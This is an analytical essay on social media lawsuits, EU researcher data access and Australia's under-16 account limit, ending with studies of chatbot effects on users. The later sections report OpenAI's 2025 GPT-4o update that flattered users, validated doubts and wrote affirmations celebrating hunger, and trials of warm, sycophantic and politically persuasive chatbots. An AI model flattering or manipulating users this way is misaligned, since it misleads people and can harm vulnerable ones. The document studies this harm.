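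On 10 August 2026 the court dismissed the appeals. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit" (quoted in MLex, *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026). The panel did not decide whether the claims about design were valid. The companies kept the parts of their Section 230 defence that had succeeded in the lower court. They can appeal the rest later, but by then they will have handed over their documents and gone through a trial.

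EFF, the digital rights group, argues that this will hurt others besides Meta. A small website that would eventually win under Section 230 must now pay for years of litigation first, and it may delete lawful posts or close its forums to avoid the risk. This is a serious drawback, and it is hard to separate from the benefit, because the early dismissals that protect a small forum would also have kept Project Mercury secret.

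State courts have been moving in the same direction. In April the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court became the first state high court to rule on the question. It unanimously let the state's lawsuit over Instagram proceed because the claims did not seek to hold Meta liable for users' content (CP24, *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules*, 2026). Massachusetts alleges that Meta designed Instagram to induce compulsive use and misled the public about its safety. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and perhaps eliminates it.

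### Why most of the later cases settled

After March the companies settled most of the cases that came close to a verdict.

| 2026 | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before a summer trial | A rural Kentucky school district, a test case for about 1,200 others | Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube all settled |
| July | R.K.C., a Florida teenager | TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled; the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta without a settlement |
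| 26 August | 47 states, Washington DC and three territories against Meta | Proposed settlement of up to $17.1 billion, during trials in California and Tennessee |
| September | Alabama against TikTok | TikTok agreed to pay at least $100 million |
| By 2 November | Kadence, 18, and Shawna, 16, in Los Angeles | All four companies settled, Snap two days before opening statements |

Of these cases, R.K.C.'s came closest to a win for Meta, which avoided a trial without paying. Kitson (2026) notes in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* that settling limits legal costs and keeps executives off the witness stand and internal papers out of public view. Sarah Gardner, a campaigner who has long criticized Snap, believes the company settled in November to keep thousands of damaging documents from coming out. Snap said only that it was pleased to have resolved the matter amicably.

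The settlement with the states is by far the largest. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The guaranteed part comes to $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The Associated Press reported in The Journal, a Colorado newspaper, that Meta had told the court penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. The settlement came just over a week into the trial, before Zuckerberg had testified. New Mexico, which had already won its own case, stayed out of the deal, and so did Florida, whose attorney general thought it too lenient.

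The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which still needed a judge's approval when the states announced them. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either one. Meta would stop showing them like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and silence notifications at night and during school hours. If rival platforms accept similar terms, Meta would pay more, the daily limit would drop to one hour, and the night block would grow to nine hours. Meta presumably set this condition because it fears that teenagers would otherwise switch apps.

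Most of these terms restrict when and for how long teenagers use the apps. Only one deals directly with ranking, by letting under-18s choose a feed that is not personalized. Few users change the settings they already have, so most teenagers will probably keep seeing the engagement-optimized feed. The independent auditor may matter more in the long run, because Meta must give it broad access to information and it can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. It is unclear how much researchers or the public will learn.

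The settlements have also undermined the system of test cases. California has grouped more than 3,000 lawsuits, and the federal courts have another group of similar size. In each, lawyers bring a few "bellwether" cases to trial so that both sides can see how often juries favour plaintiffs and how much they award. Goldman told Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, that the method is a form of statistical sampling and fails if the parties withdraw the sampled cases. If all 3,000 California plaintiffs received what K.G.M. did, the total would be $18 billion. But one win is very weak evidence about the rest, because plaintiffs with only a 10% chance in a typical case would still win the first trial one time in ten.

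Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have "some decent defenses, especially on causation", since it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a specific person. He thinks the companies are settling cases they might win because their argument is subtle and juries don't like them. If he is right, the settlements reflect how the companies expect jurors to react more than the strength of the evidence of harm. Carolina Rossini, a law professor at the University of Massachusetts, pointed out that a settlement is not an admission of liability and does not set a legal precedent. The terms of the individual settlements in Los Angeles are confidential, so the remaining plaintiffs cannot use them to judge what their own cases are worth.

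## Europe's data-access rules and Australia's under-16 limit

Lawsuits stop producing internal evidence when they end, and by late 2026 the social media companies had settled most of the cases that might have produced more. Legislatures have other options. The European Union has ordered the largest platforms to open their data to researchers, in the hope that better evidence will settle the disputes. Australia acted without waiting for that evidence, and since December 2025 it has required platforms to stop children under 16 from holding accounts.

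### How outsiders lost access

For most of the 2010s, researchers could collect posts in bulk through a platform's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data. Facebook sharply restricted its API after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had passed data on up to 87 million users to the political consultancy.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University got round the restrictions by collecting data directly from users. Thousands of volunteers installed their browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that the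 only such people were advertisers. An FTC official then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook's legal justification was therefore weak, although the Cambridge Analytica scandal had given it a real reason to be wary of academics.

Larger losses of access followed, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Twitter, by then under Elon Musk, withdrew free API access for academics in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed outsiders which public posts on Facebook and Instagram drew the most reactions. Meta offered approved researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library, and TikTok had opened its own research API, which Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) call "mysteriously incomplete and buggy" in *If at first you don't succeed*.

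X still sold its data, charging $5,000 a month for "Pro" access, or $120,000 for a two-year project, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*.

### Article 40, step by step

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to services used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. Each of these services must assess the "systemic risks" that come from its design, including its algorithms, and from how people use it (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Act lists illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic debate, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. This list covers both of the big disputes about ranking, over polarization and over teenagers. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide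 turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion.

The companies write these risk assessments themselves. Article 40 gives outsiders a way to check them, with one route for public data and another for non-public data.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts and their reaction counts | What individual users saw, moderation decisions, results of internal tests |
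| Who may apply | Researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers at a university or other research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| In force since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers apply to the company for public data, while the regulator requests non-public data on their behalf.

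An applicant for non-public data must meet seven conditions. They must work for a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure. They must explain why they need the data, for the period requested, to study a systemic risk in the EU. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They can apply through the regulator in their own country, but it only gives an opinion. In practice Ireland decides most cases, because it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services on the EU's list in September 2025 (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

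If the regulator approves the researcher, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator rules on the objection, and the two sides can try mediation. A platform that thinks a researcher has no right to any data may have to challenge the request under Irish law, within a tight time limit, according to the law firm guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (Matheson).

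A platform therefore can't refuse a request because it dislikes the question. That is a large improvement on the 2020 election project, where academics could study only what Meta allowed. The exception for trade secrets could still limit access a great deal. X has already withheld its ranking weights "for security reasons", and a company could object on similar grounds if a researcher asked for its weights.

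### What the first year produced

Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They and a third colleague wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not return, and for non-public material such as reported posts and internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because the application failed five of the seven conditions. The team could not prove that they were university researchers because their documents were not in a language the Irish authority accepted.

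They mostly blame themselves for applying too early, before the regulators had published much guidance. They advise treating an application as a legal filing that needs a university's lawyers and data security staff from the start. A well-funded university can manage that, but many good researchers don't work at one.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had not approved any, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg, according to Bruns's notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The portal had therefore led to no studies of non-public data more than ten months after it opened.

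The wait for results is likely to continue. Gauthier and colleagues took about two and a half years from their experiment on X to publication. If a researcher won approval in early 2027 and worked at the same pace, the results would appear in mid-2029, nearly seven years after the EU adopted the Act, and a child who was 12 then would be 18 or 19.

Enforcement has gone faster on public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for restricting researchers' access to data. X had applied narrow eligibility rules, reviewed applications slowly, set tight quotas, and used its terms of service to ban scraping, the automatic copying of data from web pages. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision means platforms cannot use prices to restrict research, turn researchers away because of their location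 or affiliation, or use contracts to ban scraping.

X's compliance plan includes free access, faster reviews and an independent audit. The Commission accepted it in July 2026 and gave X six months, though the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission has also made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on researcher access (DW, *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta settled another part of its case on 30 November 2026 with binding commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation. Those commitments, as described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, do not cover researchers.

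Researchers who get access can still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and colleagues tested the research tools of Meta and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's "For You" feed showed to accounts they ran, then requested the same posts through the tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because it covers only accounts above a certain number of followers. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate for political posts was roughly twice as high. TikTok's tool also returned only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the website sends with each post. The missing information included labels showing that the platform had moderated a post or lowered its ranking.

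These gaps would probably lead a researcher using the tools to underestimate how much misinformation people saw, because platforms remove the worst posts, some only after they have reached millions of people. Bekavac and colleagues found the gaps only because they had collected the posts independently, which is a strong argument for protecting scraping.

### What the data could settle, and the objections to sharing them

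Article 40 does not let researchers experiment on users' feeds, but the Commission's detailed rules let them request the results of experiments that the companies constantly run on random groups of users. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people and Project Mercury, which outsiders learned of only through a lawsuit, are examples of what may exist. Old test results could do more to settle the dispute than millions of posts. Researchers would have to know what to ask for, though, and Weller said the data catalogues that platforms must publish are still very superficial.

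Platforms object that researchers might mishandle personal data. This objection is weak for public posts, since X sold much the same data to anyone who paid, as Bekavac and Palmieri point out. It is stronger for non-public data. A record of everything a person watched for a year can reveal their health, religion or sexuality, and may still be identifiable without their name. Strict security conditions are reasonable for such data, but if they bar a research team from sharing it, other teams can't check the results.

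American politicians have attacked the DSA as censorship, and US officials condemned the fine on X. The objection has some force against the duty to reduce systemic risks, because "negative effects on civic discourse" is a vague phrase and a company that fears a large fine may remove lawful posts to be safe. It is much weaker against Article 40, which doesn't require companies to remove anything.

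### Australia's minimum age

Australia's parliament passed its under-16 law in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and YouTube must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty, and parents cannot consent to an exception.

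The Australian government said that social media was harming children and that raising the minimum age would give them more time to develop before using it. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says the law protects children from features that encourage them to spend more time on screens and from the harmful content those features show them. That argument is partly about ranking, but the law removes under-16s' accounts without changing how platforms rank content. A child can still legally watch YouTube without signing in. YouTube objected that parents would lose the controls they had set on their children's accounts.

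The wife of Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, read Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* and urged him to act, and his state's proposal helped start the national one. In October 2024 more than 140 academics and organisations signed an open letter opposing a ban as "too blunt an instrument". They warned that it would cut children off from support and do nothing to improve the products children would join at 16. Parliament then gave the public about a day to comment on the bill.

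The most obvious free-speech objection is that teenagers discuss politics online and will soon be voters. Two 15-year-olds backed by a campaign group, and separately Reddit, challenged the law in the High Court in late 2025, arguing that it burdens the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. The government can reply that under-16s may still read public posts and speak elsewhere, but reading posts doesn't let them join the discussion, and groups that organise through social media have no easy substitute.

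The privacy objection concerns adults too, because a platform cannot tell who is under 16 without estimating everyone's age. A trial for the Australian government, published in 2025, found that software that estimates age from a face came within 18 months of the true age about 85% of the time. Many 15-year-olds will therefore pass as 16, and some 17-year-olds will fail. Identity documents are more accurate but more intrusive, and the law forbids platforms from making a government document the only option.

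In their *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026), Europe's privacy regulators advise platforms to avoid age checks that clearly identify users, and not to rely on the DSA's child protection rules alone to justify storing a user's age permanently. Checks that follow this advice protect privacy better but may be easier to fool.

### What the first evaluations found

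In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. That total doesn't show how many children stopped using social media, because children often have accounts on several platforms, some accounts are unused, and a child who loses one can open another. The eSafety Commissioner's survey is a better measure of the effect. It covers just over 4,000 people and is part of a two-year study, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the main results.

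| Share of under-16s who | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Social media account ownership fell by about a fifth and use by about a twentieth. Ownership fell significantly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Critics had feared that children would move to chatbots, but the survey found no significant change in chatbot use, according to Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026).

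Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia reached a similar conclusion in the *British Medical Journal*. They surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and three months after, and found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or supply a photo. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used someone else's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16.

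Australia's government compared the limit to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is a fair defence of imperfect compliance, since some teenagers drink in every country with such a law. It is a weaker defence of the law itself, because the harm alcohol does to children is not seriously disputed, while the harm from social media is. A shop assistant who checks a driving licence also keeps no record of it, whereas an online age check may leave one.

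The regulator blames weak age checks. In March it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and at the end of July it said its investigations were continuing. In June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

### Why the first year cannot show whether the limit helps

These figures measure whether children left social media, not whether leaving helped them. At the current level of compliance, any benefit will be hard to detect even in the full two-year study. Suppose that a child who gives up social media gains 0.22 SD in well-being, one of the higher estimates, which Burnell and colleagues reached by pooling experiments. If only some children give it up, the average gain shrinks in proportion to their share, and the 16/*d*² rule gives the number of people needed for a simple comparison.

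| Share of under-16s who stop using social media | Average gain (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (the fall by March 2026) | 0.01 | about 170,000 |
| 43% (half of all users) | 0.09 | about 1,800 |
| 85.9% (all users) | 0.19 | about 450 |

Surveying the same children repeatedly would cut these numbers, perhaps by half, but 85,000 is still far more than 4,000. A null result in 2027 would therefore be nearly certain whether or not social media is harmful. Opponents could cite it as proof that the limit was pointless, and supporters could answer that nobody had really tried the limit. Stricter enforcement would make the law more intrusive but produce much better evidence.

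Researchers also need a comparison group, which is hard to find because the law applied to the whole country on the same day. The obvious choice is teenagers just over 16. In the *British Medical Journal* study, their social media use rose while use at 14 and 15 fell, which may mean that the law prevented a rise among the younger group. But the study had only 408 participants across three age groups, so a small difference could easily be due to chance. Older teenagers are also affected by the law if their younger friends leave.

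A working age limit could in principle reveal any system-wide benefit that trials on individuals miss, because children would leave the platforms together. But four in five children are still on them, so those who obey the law may be cut off from friends who are still online and miss any benefit of leaving as a group.

Other countries may provide the missing comparison. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have taken steps toward similar laws, according to Xinhua's June report, and Denmark and Malaysia announced plans before Australia's limit took effect. The proposed age limit is 15 in Denmark and France, for example, and 16 in Spain. If the laws take effect at different times, researchers can compare countries before and after, as they did with US colleges when Facebook was spreading. The results would be less certain because countries differ from one another more than colleges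 do.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

Haidt and Rausch's case for acting early implies a threshold of *W*/(*W* + *I*) for the probability that the platforms are unsafe, where *W* is the cost of restricting them wrongly and *I* the cost of ignoring a real danger. That threshold assumes that the restriction works. If the restriction prevents only a fraction *e* of the harm, the condition becomes

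$$p > \frac{W}{W + e \cdot I}$$

If ignoring a real danger is four times as harmful as restricting social media wrongly, a restriction that prevents all the harm is justified when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 20%. One that prevents only a fifth of the harm needs a probability above 56%. This somewhat overstates the difference, because children who evade the limit also keep whatever they valued about social media. But the age checks and loss of privacy affect everybody, including adults, even when children evade the limit. An age limit that children easily evade therefore needs stronger evidence of harm than a strict one does.

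Europe's approach has the opposite weakness. Its direct burdens are small, mostly paperwork and some risk to privacy, but it protects nobody until someone obtains the data, publishes a result and persuades a regulator to act, which can take years. If the platforms are as dangerous as Haidt and Rausch believe, they will do serious harm during that wait, but if Odgers is right, the EU will have avoided a mistake that may be hard to undo, since the Australian government has responded to disappointing figures by proposing larger fines.

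Governments can both set an age limit and give researchers access to platform data, and an age limit gives them an extra reason to open the data. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to establish whether new protections for teenagers work when the platforms hold the evidence. The Australian figures published so far come from children's own reports of their use, while the companies have records of actual use. Independent researchers in Australia have no legal right comparable to Article 40, and the European law covers only risks in the EU. If France, Greece or Spain brings in an age limit, researchers could use Article 40 to study it, provided a regulator has begun approving applications by then.

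## ChatGPT's flattering update and the trials of how chatbots affect users

Facebook's staff knew things about its feed for years before outsiders did, but the best-known fault in a chatbot's expressed values became public within days. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then ran on. The new version flattered people so heavily that they complained at once, and OpenAI withdrew it within a week. But nobody can tell from a single answer whether chatbots make people lonelier or change how they vote, so researchers have had to run experiments, most of them lasting days or weeks.

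### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. It began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

The new version praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. On 30 April, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that several journalists had contacted him about the fault (Willison, 2025).

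OpenAI's staff monitored user feedback and internal data over the weekend. Late on Sunday they edited the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI trains a chat model partly by having it write answers to many prompts and scoring each answer with several "reward signals", such as whether it is correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In simplified form, the reward for an answer *r* is

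$$R(r) = \sum_k w_k \, s_k(r)$$

where each *s* is a signal and each *w* is its weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press to rate an answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. With no weight on ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.2. If ratings get a weight of 0.3, its lead shrinks to 0.08, but it still wins, so a test of this change alone would show no problem. If a second change, such as a new way of using memories of past conversations, lowers the honest answer's score by 0.12, the flattering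 answer wins by 0.04.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small random group. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines said the model should avoid it. The company chose to trust the good results over the testers' unease and launched the update. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

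This is an unusually candid account, but OpenAI gave no weights or test scores that outsiders could use to check it. It also explains only the sudden change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before the update, and that the update made the problem much worse. People noticed the jump in flattery because everyone got it in the same week and could compare it with what they remembered, but they had no such baseline for the milder flattery that came before.

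### User ratings compared with engagement

A thumbs-up resembles the engagement signals that feeds use. It arrives within seconds, it costs the company almost nothing to collect, and someone has to decide how much it counts. But it is better evidence of what people want than a comment is, because a user who is angry with ChatGPT's answer can press thumbs-down. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a comment 30 points whether it was friendly or angry. A feed that rewards comments can therefore drift towards provoking people, while a chatbot that learns from ratings is more likely to drift towards pleasing them.

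Both signals record immediate reactions. OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, because early reactions can mislead, as they did in Facebook's two-year test of a ranking with fewer quality terms. Still, a person can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

OpenAI also uses a measure close to engagement. Its A/B tests track "usage patterns" alongside ratings and side-by-side preferences, so how much people use a new model can influence whether it launches, though the company has not said how strongly.

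### Do warmer chatbots make people lonelier?

A month before the faulty update, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published the first large trial of ChatGPT's effects on users' social lives. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the team registered its research questions in advance and paid each participant $100.

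The first version of the paper reported that people who used the voice versions ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. But this analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, and the voices made people use it longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text). Adjusting for something the treatment changed can produce a difference between groups that isn't real. A revised version found no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

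Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for how they had started. Heavy use may isolate people, or people having a bad month may turn to a chatbot. Researchers face the same uncertainty about teenagers and social media. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not rule out the season or the holidays as the cause. With about 327 people per version, the trial could detect effects down to roughly 0.22 SD by the 16/*d*² rule, or somewhat smaller because the team had measured loneliness beforehand. It would have missed effects as small as those in the social media research.

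Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, took a more precise approach. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings researchers can edit because Meta has released it publicly. First they found a direction *v* in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the person's life. Then they added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

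$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the model's normal internal activity and *λ* sets how warm the model is, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). In a trial of 2,028 British adults, each person talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey a month later.

Participants initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Their attachment did not fade. Sadness at saying goodbye to the chatbot was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew over the month. Users seemed to want the conversations more while enjoying them less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. Both enjoyment and attachment were highest at a moderate dose. The researchers estimate that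 the typical model released in 2025 had a dose of about 0.28, on the warm side of neutral.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. Their study is the best evidence that ratings collected after one conversation mislead developers.

Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. Given how many people finished, a simple comparison between the daily and single-conversation groups could reliably detect a difference of about 0.10 SD. The result rules out a large average benefit, but 0.10 SD is still three times the size of the effects that ranking changes seem to have on polarization.

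Some studies find that chatbots benefit users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a six-week study in which students with access to a wellness chatbot had better well-being at the end than students without it. But it also cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

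The longest study to follow the same users over time is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensely at the start tended to do so at follow-up too. Those who were heavily engaged at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

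Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with other people. They may be right, but they measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so a lonely year could have affected all three. The proposed effect through this pathway is also tiny. One SD more chatbot use went with 0.17 SD less time with people, and one SD more time with people went with about 0.15 SD more well-being. Multiplying the two implies a loss of about 0.025 SD in well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not return for the follow-up, so their outcomes are unknown.

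Developers are also giving chatbots longer memories, which could deepen attachment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile drawn from a survey, and some had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it had information about them. Personalisation did change how people sought advice and what they shared. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory made no difference to how much people liked the chatbot. But five days is very short for a relationship, and the Google DeepMind trial was designed to detect effects of 0.30 SD or more, so it may have missed smaller ones.

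### Does flattery distort judgement?

The April update prompted fears that flattering chatbots would make people more stubborn. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, supported part of this concern. After discussing a personal conflict with a flattering model, people were less willing to repair the relationship, possibly because the model mentioned the other person's point of view less often. They also trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

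*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do harm.

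By the end, people with the flattering version were almost as willing to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no different. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that always seems understanding makes human friends seem like harder work.

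That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The study had about 340 people per group, so 0.20 SD is roughly the smallest effect it could reliably detect, and the estimate may be too high. The team had also registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome. Two of the main outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility, did not change.

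The strongest evidence against the fear that flattering chatbots make people stubborn comes from the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much money to give a stranger and which policies to support. They first said which way they were leaning. Then some talked to a chatbot, some talked to one instructed to flatter more, and others decided alone.

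The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it ended up closer together than people who decided alone. The gap between those who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other shrank by 0.22 SD. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

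The likely explanation is that a flattering chatbot still tells people things they didn't know. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 SD. Extra flattery weakened this effect, and people with the more flattering version decided much as they would have without advice. Flattery therefore did harm in that people lost the benefit of the advice.

These studies disagree mostly because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a neutral one. A flattering chatbot can be better than none and still worse than a frank one. The tasks also differ, since few people have as much pride at stake in a hypothetical share portfolio as in a quarrel with a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann measured each decision straight after the conversation, so their results are little evidence of what a habit lasting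 years would do.

The trials also differ on whether people want flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled versions of a chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results fit a preference for moderate flattery, similar to the preference for moderate warmth that Kirk and colleagues found. If people do prefer moderate flattery, competition for users should stop developers from making chatbots ever more flattering, but also discourage them from removing flattery altogether.

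### Chatbots that argue for a political side

In December 2025 *Nature* and *Science* published two large studies in which researchers instructed chatbots to change people's political opinions. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews both. In the first, by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves. The shift was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points in 2025, according to an AFP report in The Star (*Studies*, 2025). The models included GPT-4o and one from the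 Chinese company DeepSeek.

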